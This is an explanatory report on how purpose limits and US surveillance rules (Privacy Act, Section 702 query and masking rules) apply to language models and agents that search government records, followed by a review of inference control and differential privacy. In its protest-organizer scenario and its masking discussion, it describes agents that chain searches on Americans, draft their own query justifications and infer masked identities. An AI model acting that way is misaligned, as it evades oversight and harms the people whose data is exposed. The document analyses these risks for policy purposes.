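# Enforcing purpose limits on general-purpose AI in government

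## Purpose limits on government data and what a language model changes

Purpose limitation is the rule that an organization may not collect personal data for one stated purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. Under this rule, a tax office that asks for a home address to mail a refund may not pass the address to an agency that wants it for something unrelated. The rule matters a great deal for governments because they can compel people to supply information and they hold records on nearly everyone. *The Privacy Act of 1974* (Stuessy, 2023) traces the American version to Watergate, the FBI's counterintelligence program of the same era, and the growth of federal data banks, which by the 1970s contained more than 1¼ billion records on American residents.

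Lawmakers wrote these rules for file cabinets and databases, where an official looks up a record by name or number. A general-purpose model is a language model that can answer many kinds of questions and carry out many kinds of tasks. Once such a model can access the records, anyone who can type a question can ask almost anything about them. Whether a purpose limit still binds depends on where it applies between a record's collection and its use.

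### The two main legal forms

In the United States, the *Privacy Act of 1974* sets purpose limits on federal agencies' records about citizens and permanent residents. An agency that asks someone for information must state the main purposes it intends to use the information for. It may keep only what is relevant and necessary to a purpose assigned to it by statute or executive order, and it may not disclose a record without the individual's written consent. The Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020) lists twelve exceptions to the consent rule, and two matter most here. Employees of the agency that holds a record may see it if they need it for their duties. The agency may also disclose it for a "routine use", which the Act defines as a use compatible with the purpose of collection.

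Despite its name, a routine use is a disclosure outside the agency, not everyday work inside it, according to a brief by the Association of Public Data Users (APDU, 2026). The agency must publish each routine use in the Federal Register and give the public 30 days to comment on a new one. Courts have not agreed on how close the purpose of disclosing a record must be to the purpose of collecting it for the two to count as compatible. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in *Ames v. DHS* that it had never settled the precise meaning of "compatible", while other courts ask for a "meaningful degree of convergence" between the two purposes.

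Under these provisions, the compatibility test applies when records leave the agency. Within the agency, an employee needs a work reason to see a record, but the Act does not require the agency to write that reason down, because need-to-know access by its own staff is exempt from the duty to log the date, nature and purpose of each disclosure. A reform proposal from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan, *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (2026), would abolish both exceptions on the ground that they have enabled systematic abuse.

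The European form is Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Organizations must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and any further processing has to be compatible with those purposes. Where neither consent nor a suitable law covers a new use, Article 6(4) requires the organization to weigh at least five things:

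- the link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of collection, especially the relationship between the person and the organization
- the nature of the data, with particular attention to categories such as health or political opinions
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymization

This test applies to new uses inside an organization as well as to disclosures, and it protects people regardless of citizenship. It also has gaps, because police work falls under a separate EU directive and national security lies outside EU law.

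A rule that requires a specific purpose in advance is hard to apply to general-purpose models. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies a British version of the same law. The ICO's *Generative AI second call for evidence*, a consultation text and not final guidance, treats building a model and building an application on top of it as separate purposes that each need a definition. The regulator warned that developers who rely on very broad purposes, such as "developing a generative AI model", will struggle to explain why they need particular data. It expected the purpose to be easier to define at the application stage. That is true of a tool that answers customer emails, but much less so of an assistant that staff can use for any task, which the ICO also lists among the possible applications. An agency that connects a general-purpose model to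 its files gets roughly that kind of assistant.

### How a model reaches records

A keyword search compares characters. The user types a name, a number or a word, and the database returns the records that contain it.

Search by meaning relies on embeddings. A trained network turns each stored passage into a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system converts the user's question in the same way and ranks the passages by how close they lie to it, commonly by the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

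sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the list for the question and d is the list for a passage. The system then returns the k highest-ranking passages, where k might be twenty. A passage can rank high without sharing any words with the question. Unless the designers set a minimum score, the user gets twenty passages even when nothing in the store answers the question.

Retrieval means fetching stored documents for a person or a model to use. According to *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026), a law journal comment on US intelligence rules, a system that uses retrieval with a model usually fetches relevant documents, places them in the model's context (the text it reads before it answers) and discards them after it responds. This does not change the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In fine-tuning, the agency trains the model further on its own records,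 which changes the weights but leaves no stored document inside the model to look up or delete. To remove one record's influence reliably, the agency may have to retrain the whole model.

Feldman argues that rules on querying and retention cannot be coherently applied to a fine-tuned model, and that current US guidance therefore encourages agencies to use retrieval, which keeps the records in a database where those rules still apply. One weakness in this argument, which Feldman acknowledges, is that models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, and the safeguards against this are imperfect. Purpose limits still seem easier to apply to retrieval than to fine-tuning, so the difficulties that remain under retrieval deserve the most attention.

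Many of them come from agents, which are models that work through a task in steps, writing their own searches, reading the results and writing more. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in such systems, lists what a single agent may access: relational databases, embedding indexes built over private documents, files, outside services and its own memory. Developers could protect privacy by filtering the final answer when models only answered questions, but with an agent, sensitive material can move at every step before that answer.

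### One question put to two systems

In a hypothetical case, an analyst has clearance to study foreign influence on American politics and may search a store of intercepted messages, intelligence reports and saved social media posts. Activists have called a large protest for Saturday, and the analyst wants to know who is organizing it.

With a keyword database, the analyst has to guess at search terms, such as *protest*, the name of the city and perhaps the name of a group. The database returns every item that contains them, including a lot of news, but misses messages that use other words. The analyst then reads the results and tries to work out who is in charge. The audit log, which reviewers can check later, would typically record the analyst's identity, the time, the search terms and the items opened. If one of the terms was an American's email address, the log contains a U.S. person query,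 meaning a search with a term likely to identify an American, and a reviewer can find it and ask for the reason.

With a model, the analyst types the question as it stands. The system fetches the twenty passages closest in meaning, including a message about a bus that leaves a church at nine and needs room for banners. A search for *protest* would have missed that message. The model reads the passages and names three people. An agent would go on to search for the email address that sent the message, then for the addresses of the people who replied, then for reports that mention any of them. Without ever typing a name, the analyst ends up with a paragraph that gives the organizers' names, roles and contacts. Nothing in the paragraph links them to a foreign government.

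The people who built the system determine how much of this is recorded. A minimal log holds only the question and the answer. A full log also holds each search the agent wrote, each passage it fetched and the stated purpose. Only the full log lets a reviewer see that the agent ran searches on Americans' addresses. A well-built agent could leave a better record than a human analyst, who does not write down every inference.

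The analyst could instead have asked a question within the assignment, such as whether a foreign government is paying for Saturday's protest. That question would probably retrieve many of the same passages, because finding out whether foreign money is behind a protest requires looking at who runs it. The proper and improper questions differ mainly in what the answer contains and what the analyst does with it.

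Saving the answer raises a further problem under the Privacy Act, which bars an agency from keeping a record of how someone exercises First Amendment rights unless a statute or the person expressly authorizes it, or the record is pertinent to an authorized law enforcement activity. According to the Department of Justice overview, the Ninth Circuit held in *Garris v. FBI* (2019) that a record kept under the law enforcement exception must be pertinent both when the agency gathers it and while it keeps it. A saved list of protest organizers looks very much like such a record. In the keyword case, the list would exist only if the analyst had written it.

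### Five points at which a limit can act

Between the gathering of a record and its eventual use there are five places where a rule or a technical control can enforce a purpose:

- Collection: whether the agency may gather and keep the record at all.
- Access: who may enter the store that holds it.
- Search: which terms a user may search for, and for what reason.
- Answer: what comes back. An example is masking, which replaces an American's name in an intelligence report with a neutral label.
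- Later use: what the user or the system may keep, share or build on afterward.

A model that works by retrieval leaves the collection rules formally intact but makes them matter more, because an agency can now query material that its staff never had time to read. It weakens access rules more, because they sort people by role, while a general-purpose assistant is more useful the more data it can reach. In the protest case, the access rule was followed but made no difference, because the analyst had clearance for the data store.

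Search comes under the most strain, as American law shows. The Privacy Act's disclosure and notice rules apply only to a "system of records", a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or another personal identifier. Coverage therefore depends on how officials look up records. Courts ask whether an agency actually retrieves by identifier. The Department of Justice overview describes a firearms tracing database that fell outside the Act because staff enter the characteristics of the gun, and a résumé that fell outside it because the agency had retrieved it by job description. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan cites an older case, in which the Veterans Administration produced lists of names for another agency by searching on psychiatric diagnosis, age and other attributes, and argues that the definition likewise fails to account for questions put to a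 model in ordinary language. The gap may be narrower than that suggests, because some courts have relaxed the test, and an AI agent that finds people and then searches for them is arguably retrieving by name, even if no employee typed one.

Some limits that search rules used to enforce must then be enforced at the answer stage. A keyword database returns documents, so limiting the documents also limits the answer, but a model can return a conclusion that appears in none of them. The White House budget office has long warned of a "mosaic effect", in which, as Stuessy explains, harmless-looking data becomes sensitive once someone combines it with other data. A model can do this combining, which used to take an analyst's time.

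Later use of data is harder to police because agents keep notes. An agent that saves what it learned in one task to speed up the next may carry facts about a person into work with a different purpose. *Purpose IR* (2026) distinguishes the authority to read a record from the authority to retain it, since an agent may need to read a rich record to complete a task without being authorized to keep all of it. The paper's software tracks which pieces of information a saved note depends on and lets through only those that the user's purpose covers. In the researchers' evaluations, this substantially reduced unauthorized retention, and the agents could still do their tasks.

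### Section 702 and the known extent of government use

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has the richest public compliance record of any US surveillance program, so it offers the best evidence on whether search limits work in practice. It lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, with help from American communications companies. This includes communications between those foreigners and Americans. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) reviews the program's procedures, including its search rules, and each review covers up to a year. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the anoni.net community, gives the government's estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

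Section 702 of FISA lapsed on June 12, 2026, but orders already issued continue until they expire, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court still oversees them, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, puts the end date at March 17, 2027. After that, without new legislation, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to renew the law through the annual defense bill, but Congress had not done so by early December. A central dispute is whether agencies should need a warrant before they search the collected data for information about Americans.

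In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to deploy their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", a phrase quoted in Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had issued interim guidance on general-purpose models in November 2024 and promised to review it every six months, but Feldman found no public revision. Feldman also writes, relying largely on press reports from 2024, that analysts use language models in classified settings to process raw collection and draft reports. Neither the quoted announcement nor Feldman's account identifies which databases the models can search or what the agencies log when a model searches them.

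## How US surveillance rules apply to a model that searches

The public does not know which Section 702 databases a language model can search, but most of the rules that such a search would have to meet are public. Four agencies receive the data: the National Security Agency (NSA), the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center. Each has minimization procedures, which govern how it keeps, masks and shares Americans' information, and querying procedures, which govern searches of raw data, meaning communications it has not yet minimized. The agencies still work under versions that the FISC approved before the law lapsed in June. Most of the legal consequences of using a model depend on whether a step it takes counts as a query and, if so, whether the query names an American.

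### The definition of a query

Section 702 defines a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" raw communications of or concerning Americans, or data about those communications. The NSA and the CIA apply a wider version that covers all raw Section 702 data, whoever it concerns. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* (2026), a note in the Texas Law Review, finds roughly the same three requirements in every agency's procedures. An analyst must meet them before searching:

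- Authorized purpose: normally foreign intelligence. The FBI may also look for evidence of a crime, but since 2024 it may not, with limited exceptions, run a search for that reason alone.
- Specific factual basis: the analyst records facts that make the search reasonably likely to find such information.
- Reasonable design: the search terms must not be overly broad.

The NSA and the FBI add steps when a search term identifies an American. An NSA analyst needs approval from the agency's lawyers. An FBI employee must write down the factual basis before running the search, according to a summary by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2024). The FBI also requires prior approval for large batches of searches and for terms that identify elected officials, candidates, journalists, religious organizations or people with academic ties. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's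 case summary, *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2024-A and Its Predecessor Certifications*, explains that the FBI's earlier procedures required the written reason only before an employee looked at the results.

In the protest case, the analyst asks who is organizing Saturday's protest and the system fetches twenty passages. The three basic requirements would seem to apply, because the analyst has used words to retrieve raw communications, and it should make no difference that the system first turns the words into a list of numbers. *Why Bother "Querying" FISA Databases When You Can "Prompt" Instead?* (2026), from the civil liberties group Restore the Fourth, warns that an analyst could escape the query rules by typing a prompt that nobody has to log or justify, which seems too pessimistic a reading of the rules. The extra steps for Americans would not apply, because the question contains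 no name, address or other term that identifies an American.

Much therefore depends on whether a search is reasonably designed, which is hard to judge when a system searches by meaning. With a keyword, a reviewer can often see the breadth of a search from the number of items it returns. A system that always returns the twenty closest passages returns the same number however carefully the question is written. Restore the Fourth gives the example of a prompt requesting every communication with a better than even chance of containing evidence about terrorism. The prompt names nobody, its purpose sounds proper, and it would very likely find some foreign intelligence. A reviewer could reject it as overly broad, but probably on no other ground.

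### Keeping, masking and sharing

Minimization rules apply whether or not anyone runs a search. Analysts are supposed to delete irrelevant information about Americans when they come across it. Most unreviewed information is deleted after five years, unless a senior official determines in writing that it serves an authorized foreign intelligence requirement (Just Security, *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, 2026).

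By default, intelligence agencies mask Americans' names in their reports with a label such as "USP1", but a name may stay if readers need it to understand the intelligence or if it is part of evidence of a crime. A reader who wants a masked name must ask the agency that wrote the report, which decides whether the reader has a legitimate need and logs the decision.

The rules for sharing data depend on where it came from. The NSA collects some of it from the internet backbone, the main cables and switches that carry traffic between networks, and minimizes that part before passing it to other agencies. Data from companies such as email providers comes through the FBI, which passes it on without minimizing it. Several agencies can therefore hold the same raw messages, each under its own procedures. In an emergency, the NSA may depart from its minimization procedures to counter an immediate threat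 to human life, but it must report that it did so (NSA, 2023).

These rules were easiest to apply when a person opened an item, decided whether it mattered and wrote about it. Retention depends on that review, and masking happens during the writing. Software that sorts and labels every message on arrival does some of this work before any analyst has a reason to look.

### Machine steps that are not queries

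In 2023 the NSA changed its procedures to exclude "processing" from the definition of a query. Processing includes converting raw data into an intelligible form and "any machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize such information". An action is not processing if it presents information for a person to inspect, or if a machine produces information and, without a person looking at it, makes affirmative use of it for investigation, intelligence analysis or prevention.

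ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications* describes processing more modestly, as work such as labeling or indexing that comes before an analyst's query and is often needed to make the query possible. Any search engine needs this kind of work. But Section 702 contains no exemption for processing, and *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* points out that the NSA's wording could let some intelligence analysis fall outside the statute's limits.

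The FISC approved the change in April 2023. It read "retrieve" as the core of the statutory definition and treated everything from the search term to the retrieved result as a single action. The court reasoned that the rules should apply when information retrieved by a search is inspected or analyzed, whether by a person or an algorithm, because Congress wrote them to protect Americans from unreasonable invasions of privacy. Indexing and labeling only put raw data into "queryable forms", and the data then remains unused until somebody retrieves it for a government purpose.

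The court applied the same reasoning to a classified NSA system that automatically creates smaller datasets from a larger pool. Analysts still had to submit an ordinary query to see anything in the smaller sets, which were also less likely to contain Americans' information. Under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, the court weighed the intrusion against the government's interest in foreign intelligence. It found that automated processing intruded little compared with human review. It also thought such processing might even improve privacy, which is plausible where a machine narrows what people then read.

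The court recognized that a machine can do harm even if nobody looks at its results. Its example was an algorithm that adds an American to a no-fly list without any human involvement. That would be affirmative use, so the exemption would not cover it.

A year later the FISC considered a CIA tool meant "to help CIA personnel review large volumes of information efficiently", according to the opinion as quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The government redacted the details, but the public parts show that the tool processes Section 702 data on arrival and that analysts must opt in to it when they submit a query. It then returns only information related to the query's terms. The CIA's procedures had no exemption for processing, but the court extended its 2023 reasoning to the tool because the tool never retrieves anything without a proper query from an analyst. In ODNI's summary,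 the court concluded that the CIA was likely to implement the tool lawfully.

The Texas Law Review note infers that the tool resembles a search engine with a language model inside, which would compute an embedding for each message as it arrives. This is a reasonable guess, but the public description would also fit older indexing software. The rulings are better evidence about the law than about the technology agencies use.

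Under US surveillance rules, computing embeddings for a whole database almost certainly counts as processing, so an agency can prepare every message for search by meaning without running a query. Labels are more troubling. A model could read each message on arrival and tag some of them as "arranges transport for demonstrations". On the court's public reasoning, this would probably still be processing as long as nobody used the tags, even though each tag is already a conclusion about the sender. An analyst would have to run a query to see the tagged messages, but the query would contain the tag and no name. There is no public information on whether any agency's labels include conclusions like this.

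### Who may start a search

The FISC did not explain at length why a machine's handling of private messages intrudes less than a person's. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* tries to fill that gap with a test of observability. It treats information inside an automated system as inert and argues that stricter legal scrutiny should apply to any action that makes the information observable outside the system. Under this test, showing a message to an analyst or putting its author on a no-fly list would trigger stricter scrutiny, but indexing the message would not.

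The argument builds on work by the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who ties invasions of privacy to human observation but leaves AI searches out of his analysis because the technology is so opaque. The note includes them. Under its test, a court can look at what enters and leaves a model, so it doesn't need to understand what happens inside. The test also avoids a weakness in the common view that only a person can invade privacy. The traveler on the no-fly list suffers a harm that others can observe, even if no official read the traveler's messages.

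The note concludes that a person has to start and justify each query, because the procedures require a factual justification before access and a model would struggle to give one without first looking at the data. AI can therefore prepare the database but cannot take over the search.

This works less well when an agent drafts both the search and the justification. Suppose the analyst has the proper assignment, to find out whether a foreign government is paying for Saturday's protest. The analyst justifies the first search, which returns the message about the bus. The agent then drafts a second search, on the sender's email address, and justifies it on the grounds that the sender is arranging transport for an event under investigation for foreign funding, so the sender's other messages are likely to show who is paying. This justification cites specific facts, and the agent wrote it before seeing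 any results from the second search. Human analysts move from one search to the next in the same way.

Requiring a reason before access therefore does not keep a person in charge. Even for the first search, the agent could draw its reason from the assignment and from finished reports. The note allows for this, since it says that current AI cannot comply *unless* it can give reasons without first accessing the protected data. Today's models can easily write such a reason, but somebody has to check whether it is good enough.

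To keep a person in charge, the law would need to require an identifiable employee to decide on each search and answer for the stated reason. The FBI's procedures already require "users" to enter the factual basis, and a court could read "users" to mean people. But an analyst who approves thirty justifications drafted by the agent in two minutes would technically meet such a requirement while exercising very little judgment. The agency would need to limit how many searches one approval can cover, or have reviewers compare a sample of the agent's reasons with the facts they cite.

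An agent that runs thirty searches, each returning twenty passages, may read 600 passages before it shows the analyst one paragraph. The note accepts that automated queries must follow the query rules, but its test, taken literally, would disregard the 600 passages because only the paragraph leaves the system. The FISC's reasoning supports the opposite conclusion, because if analysis by an algorithm counts as much as analysis by a person, each of the thirty retrievals is a query. An agent that reads one result to choose its next search also seems to be making affirmative use of information for intelligence analysis, which the NSA's definition of processing excludes.

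The court's approach is better because it would require a reason for each search on an American's address, while the literal observability test would require one only for the final answer. But the tools described in the published rulings ran only when an analyst entered a query, and no public ruling deals with an agent that writes its own queries.

### The case that models weaken the rules

Just Security's July 2026 article on AI and warrantless surveillance presents the Brennan Center's argument that language models weaken three of the main protections even if agencies follow the written procedures. The Brennan Center is a law and policy institute that favors stricter surveillance law.

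The five-year retention limit worked partly because agencies had too few people to review everything. A model could write foreign intelligence justifications for keeping huge numbers of messages, and the official who has to sign them could not examine each one. Analysts might also mark more material as potentially valuable, hoping a model would later find a connection in it. The limit would still exist, but agencies would delete much less data under it.

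A model that reads several reports together may infer who is masked as "USP1". No one has then asked the agency for the name, and no log shows that anyone learned it. Even a wrong inference could affect which leads an investigator follows. Experiments would have to measure how often models succeed, but the legal gap exists regardless, because the masking rules cover requests for a name and not guesses about it.

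The article's example of querying is much like the protest case. The special rules for Americans depend on the search using a term that identifies an American, and a model can find an organizer without such a term by, in effect, searching everyone's messages.

The article argues from how the technology works and documents no case in which a model has had these effects on Section 702 data. Its three points are not equally strong. The querying argument somewhat overstates the gap, since a question without a name must still meet the general standard, and an agent's later search on an email address should trigger the additional rules. The retention argument depends on how officials behave, and an agency could use the same technology to find and delete irrelevant messages sooner. Masking is the hardest protection to defend with existing procedures, because a model can undermine it after every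 search rule has been satisfied.

The FISC answers criticism of any single rule by judging the rules together. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* describes the court's reasoning in its 2024 opinion. Targeting rules limit collection to foreigners abroad who are likely to have foreign intelligence, minimization rules remove or obscure much of the irrelevant information about Americans, and querying rules again require a foreign intelligence purpose when the data is searched. The court held that these protections together make searches for Americans reasonable, so each search doesn't need its own constitutional inquiry.

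Part of the court's argument still holds for language models. The targeting rules limit what the government collects, and a model cannot retrieve what was never collected. But the argument also depends on minimization and querying rules that compensate for each other's weaknesses. If the same software makes it easier to keep data, identify masked people and find Americans without naming them, these protections weaken together. The court would then have to weigh the balance again, using evidence about what the software does. The targeting rules also may not be enough on their own, because the FISC itself noted, according to the Clearinghouse summary, that the program probably acquires large amounts of private information about Americans.

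The court's answer also does not cover surveillance under Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that governs most collection abroad. That order permits bulk collection with no specific target. No court reviews its rules, and the FBI has no specific rules for searching that data for information about Americans, according to Just Security. If a model had access to both kinds of data, court-approved rules would govern its searches of only one.

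The public doesn't know how far the FISC has gone into these questions in secret. Just Security reports that whatever the court has written specifically about AI in the Section 702 program remains classified. The published opinions leave out how the NSA's dataset system and the CIA's tool work. A March 2026 ruling on the filter tools analysts use to sort search results was still classified when The American Prospect (2026) described it in May. In June, the Cato Institute (2026) wrote that the government was still blocking Senator Ron Wyden's attempts to get a FISC opinion released.

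### The split over warrants

American courts disagree about whether the government needs a warrant before it searches Section 702 data for information about an American. The main case against the FISC's position is *United States v. Hasbajrami*. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) traces the case to September 2011, when authorities arrested Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident, as he was about to fly to Turkey on the way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and was sentenced to 180 months. The government disclosed only afterward that some of its evidence derived from warrantless Section 702 surveillance.

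In 2019 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government may collect an American's emails without a warrant when they come in through lawful surveillance of a foreigner. But the court treated searching the stored emails as a separate event under the Fourth Amendment that must be reasonable in itself, much as police need a warrant to search a phone they have lawfully seized. It worried that a huge store of messages, searchable on demand, starts to resemble a dragnet. It sent the case back for an inquiry into the searches the government had run.

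The district court ruled in early 2025 that such searches presumptively require a warrant. The foreign intelligence exception applies only if getting a warrant would hinder the government, and these searches had stretched over many months. The court found the searches unreasonable even if the exception applied. It still declined to exclude the evidence against Hasbajrami, because the agents had followed court-approved procedures in good faith. A second appeal was pending in March 2026.

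The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) held in 2024 that a search using an American's name or address is not a separate Fourth Amendment event and needs no warrant. According to the Congressional Research Service, if the Second Circuit sides with the district court, the FISC could go on approving warrantless searches while trial courts in the Second Circuit exclude the resulting evidence. Excluding evidence would not help people the government never prosecutes, such as protest organizers whose names end up in an intelligence file.

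The Texas Law Review note agrees with the FISC. It argues that a phone may contain most of a person's life, while Section 702 data contains only an American's contacts with foreign targets, and its volume does not make it equally revealing. This is a fair objection to the comparison with phones, but it weakens as models get better at combining scattered messages with background knowledge, because the same messages then reveal more about the person. Better models also strengthen the Second Circuit's concern about scale. The court cited an estimate that the program was acquiring almost 250 million emails a year by 2011, far more than people could read.

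Supporters of warrantless searches also make a practical argument. ODNI says that a search for an American is often the first step in detecting a threat, when agencies may not yet have probable cause, the level of suspicion that a warrant requires. Critics reply that searches without court review let the government avoid the Fourth Amendment. The dispute was prominent in the weeks before the law lapsed. In *The 702 Ultimatum*, Guariglia (2026) described the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as a warrant requirement "or bust". A day later the House failed to pass even a short extension, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). A dispute over an intelligence nomination also contributed to the lapse, according to Just Security.

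Three bills in the current Congress, S.3893, S.4082 and H.R.7901, would require a warrant for access to Americans' information in Section 702 data. How such a law would affect a model's searches depends on what triggers the warrant requirement. A rule tied to search terms would not cover the question about who is organizing Saturday's protest. It would cover the agent's follow-up search on the sender's address, provided that the law treats a term written by software like one typed by an analyst. If the first twenty passages already contain the organizers' names, the agent can answer without a follow-up search, and the analyst gets the names without a warrant. A question about the pastor of a particular church is borderline because it clearly identifies someone without naming them, and a court might well treat the description as a term for an American.

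Restore the Fourth proposes a much earlier trigger, with the law treating every intake of an American's communications by a model as a query for warrants and public reporting. This would cover the protest question, but also much legitimate work. No one can know which passages the system will retrieve until it has searched, so the government would need probable cause about people it had not yet identified. If "intake" includes computing embeddings, the agency would need a warrant before indexing an American's message, a step that the FISC placed outside the query rules in 2023. The proposal is more workable as a reporting rule, because after a search, software can count the retrieved passages that involve known Americans.

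A warrant requirement could also apply after the search but before the answer. The system would retrieve the passages but withhold any American's messages and identity until the government obtained a warrant. This fits the observability argument and would cover questions that name nobody. The software would have to recognize Americans reliably in messages that often don't give a nationality, and withhold conclusions about them as well as their words. The analyst might still need a separate procedure for emergencies, and the government would still have to establish probable cause, perhaps using the passages the system was allowed to show.

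## What theory says about controlling answers instead of access

A system that searches freely and then withholds part of the answer, as in the last of the warrant proposals, faces a problem that database researchers have studied since the 1970s. Statistical offices and hospitals wanted to release totals and averages from confidential files without exposing anyone in them. But a user can often combine permitted answers to work out a forbidden fact. Research on preventing this is called inference control.

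### Permitted answers that add up

Suppose an office lets staff ask for salary totals but keeps individual salaries secret. A user asks for the total of all 100 salaries and gets $6,240,000. The user then asks for the total without one particular employee and gets $6,142,000. That employee earns the difference, $98,000. A rule that every total must cover at least 50 people would permit both questions, and a reviewer who saw only one of them would find nothing wrong.

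The office can stop this by recording which people each answered question covers. Before giving a new total, the software checks whether someone could work out one person's salary by adding and subtracting the new total and earlier ones. This check needs only the lists of people, not their salaries.

An example in Shmatikov's university lecture *Query Auditing* shows that yes-or-no facts are harder to protect than arbitrary numbers. A file records whether each of four people, W, X, Y and Z, attended a meeting, and the system gives only counts. It reports that one person among W, X and Y attended, one of Y and Z, and one of X and Z. Many combinations of arbitrary numbers would fit these sums, but only one combination of yes-or-no answers does. X and Y must have the same answer, because each has the opposite answer to Z. They cannot both have attended, since the first count would then be at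 least two. So W and Z attended and X and Y did not, and the counts reveal this even though each covered at least two people.

AI agents have already worked out masked values from counts they were permitted to see, which *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes as a modern instance of this database problem.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

A reviewer checking a log afterward can safely test whether an answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal protected information. A live system cannot safely use the same test to decide which questions to refuse, because the user sees the refusals and can learn from them.

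Suppose a system holds three secret numbers, a, b and c. A user asks for the largest and learns that it is 9. The user then asks for the larger of a and b. If that is also 9, the system answers, because the answer doesn't reveal the exact value of c. If it is less than 9, the system refuses, because answering would reveal that c is 9. Because the system refuses only in that case, a user who knows the rule can conclude from the refusal that c is 9.

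A refusal can also expose several people at once. In another of Shmatikov's examples, three values lie between 0 and 100, and the system refuses any answer that would reveal any one of them too precisely. It refuses to give the sum of the first two, which means that both are near 0 or both are near 100. It then gives the sum of the second and third as 50, so the first two must both be near 0 and the third near 50.

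Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy in 2005 called simulatable auditing. The system decides whether to answer a new question based only on that question and the earlier questions and answers, without looking at the new question's true answer. Since the user already knows everything that went into the decision, the user learns nothing new from a refusal. The system can do this by considering every set of values that fits the earlier answers and refusing if the new answer would expose someone under any of them.

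The drawback is that the system also refuses harmless questions. In the example with three numbers, a and b might both be below 9, so the system must always refuse to give the larger of the two, even when one of them is 9. How often this happens depends on the kind of question. Nabar, Marthi and colleagues found in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (2006) that a large database can answer questions about sums with few refusals. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes a method for mixtures of sums, maximums, minimums and other statistics.

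The same leak would affect a system that searches intercepted messages and withholds Americans' information until the government gets a warrant. An analyst might ask whether the pastor of a particular church is arranging buses to the protest. If the system replies "nothing found" when it has no relevant messages and "withheld" when it does, the analyst can infer from the second reply that the pastor probably appears in them. To avoid this, the system would have to decide whether to refuse based on the question alone, before it searches, so it would also refuse when there was nothing to protect.

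### Making the answers less exact

Another approach is to answer every question but add a small random error. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, studied how large the errors have to be to protect privacy. Their database holds a secret yes or no for each of *n* people, and a user may ask how many people in any chosen group have a yes. They proved that if the errors stay well below the square root of *n* (100 for a database of 10,000 people), a user who asks enough questions can efficiently reconstruct almost the whole database.

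The attacker looks for a list of yeses and noes that fits every answer to within the system's error. A list that is wrong about 1,000 of the 10,000 people will typically miscount the yeses in a randomly chosen half of the population by about 16 or more. If the system's errors never exceed 5, asking for the counts in a dozen random halves will very probably rule that list out. Eliminating every bad list takes many thousands of questions, but software can ask them, and any list that survives must be right about nearly everyone.

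According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, this discovery led directly to differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect an answer. A randomized procedure M satisfies it if, for every two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.105. Repeated questions weaken the guarantee. If two answers each have a guarantee of ε, the guarantee for both together is only 2ε, so an agency has to limit the total ε across all answers.

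For the payroll, suppose nobody earns more than $200,000 and the office chooses ε = 1 for each total. A standard method adds random noise with an average size of $200,000. The total for 100 people is then off by about 3 percent on average, but someone who subtracts one noisy total from the other learns almost nothing about a salary of $98,000. With 100,000 employees at similar pay, the same noise would be about 0.003 percent of the total. The guarantee also limits what *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* calls tracing attacks, which try to determine whether someone's data is in a file.

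Differential privacy suits statistics because a good statistic hardly depends on any one person. It doesn't suit questions about a named person, because a useful answer has to depend on that person's data. Suppose a system must answer yes or no when asked whether a particular person organized a protest, and only that person's record bears on the answer. At ε = 0.1, the system cannot guarantee being right more than 52.5 percent of the time. At ε = 1, the limit is 73 percent, which is still too low to be useful to an investigator. Under differential privacy, an agency could publish how many protests had foreign funding, but an analyst couldn't find out who paid for a particular one.

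### Purpose labels

None of these methods depends on why someone asks. Byun, Bertino and Li (2004), in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, built purpose into the access check, on the ground that privacy policies mainly concern which data may serve which purpose. An organization arranges its purposes in a tree, with general ones at the top and specific ones below. Each piece of data carries a list of allowed purposes and a list of prohibited ones. A request for purpose *p* succeeds only if

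p ∈ Allowed↓ and p ∉ Prohibited↕

The down arrow adds everything beneath the listed purposes in the tree, and the double arrow adds everything above and beneath them. A company might allow direct marketing with a customer's data but prohibit marketing by email. A request for marketing by phone then succeeds, but a request for direct marketing in general fails because it could include email.

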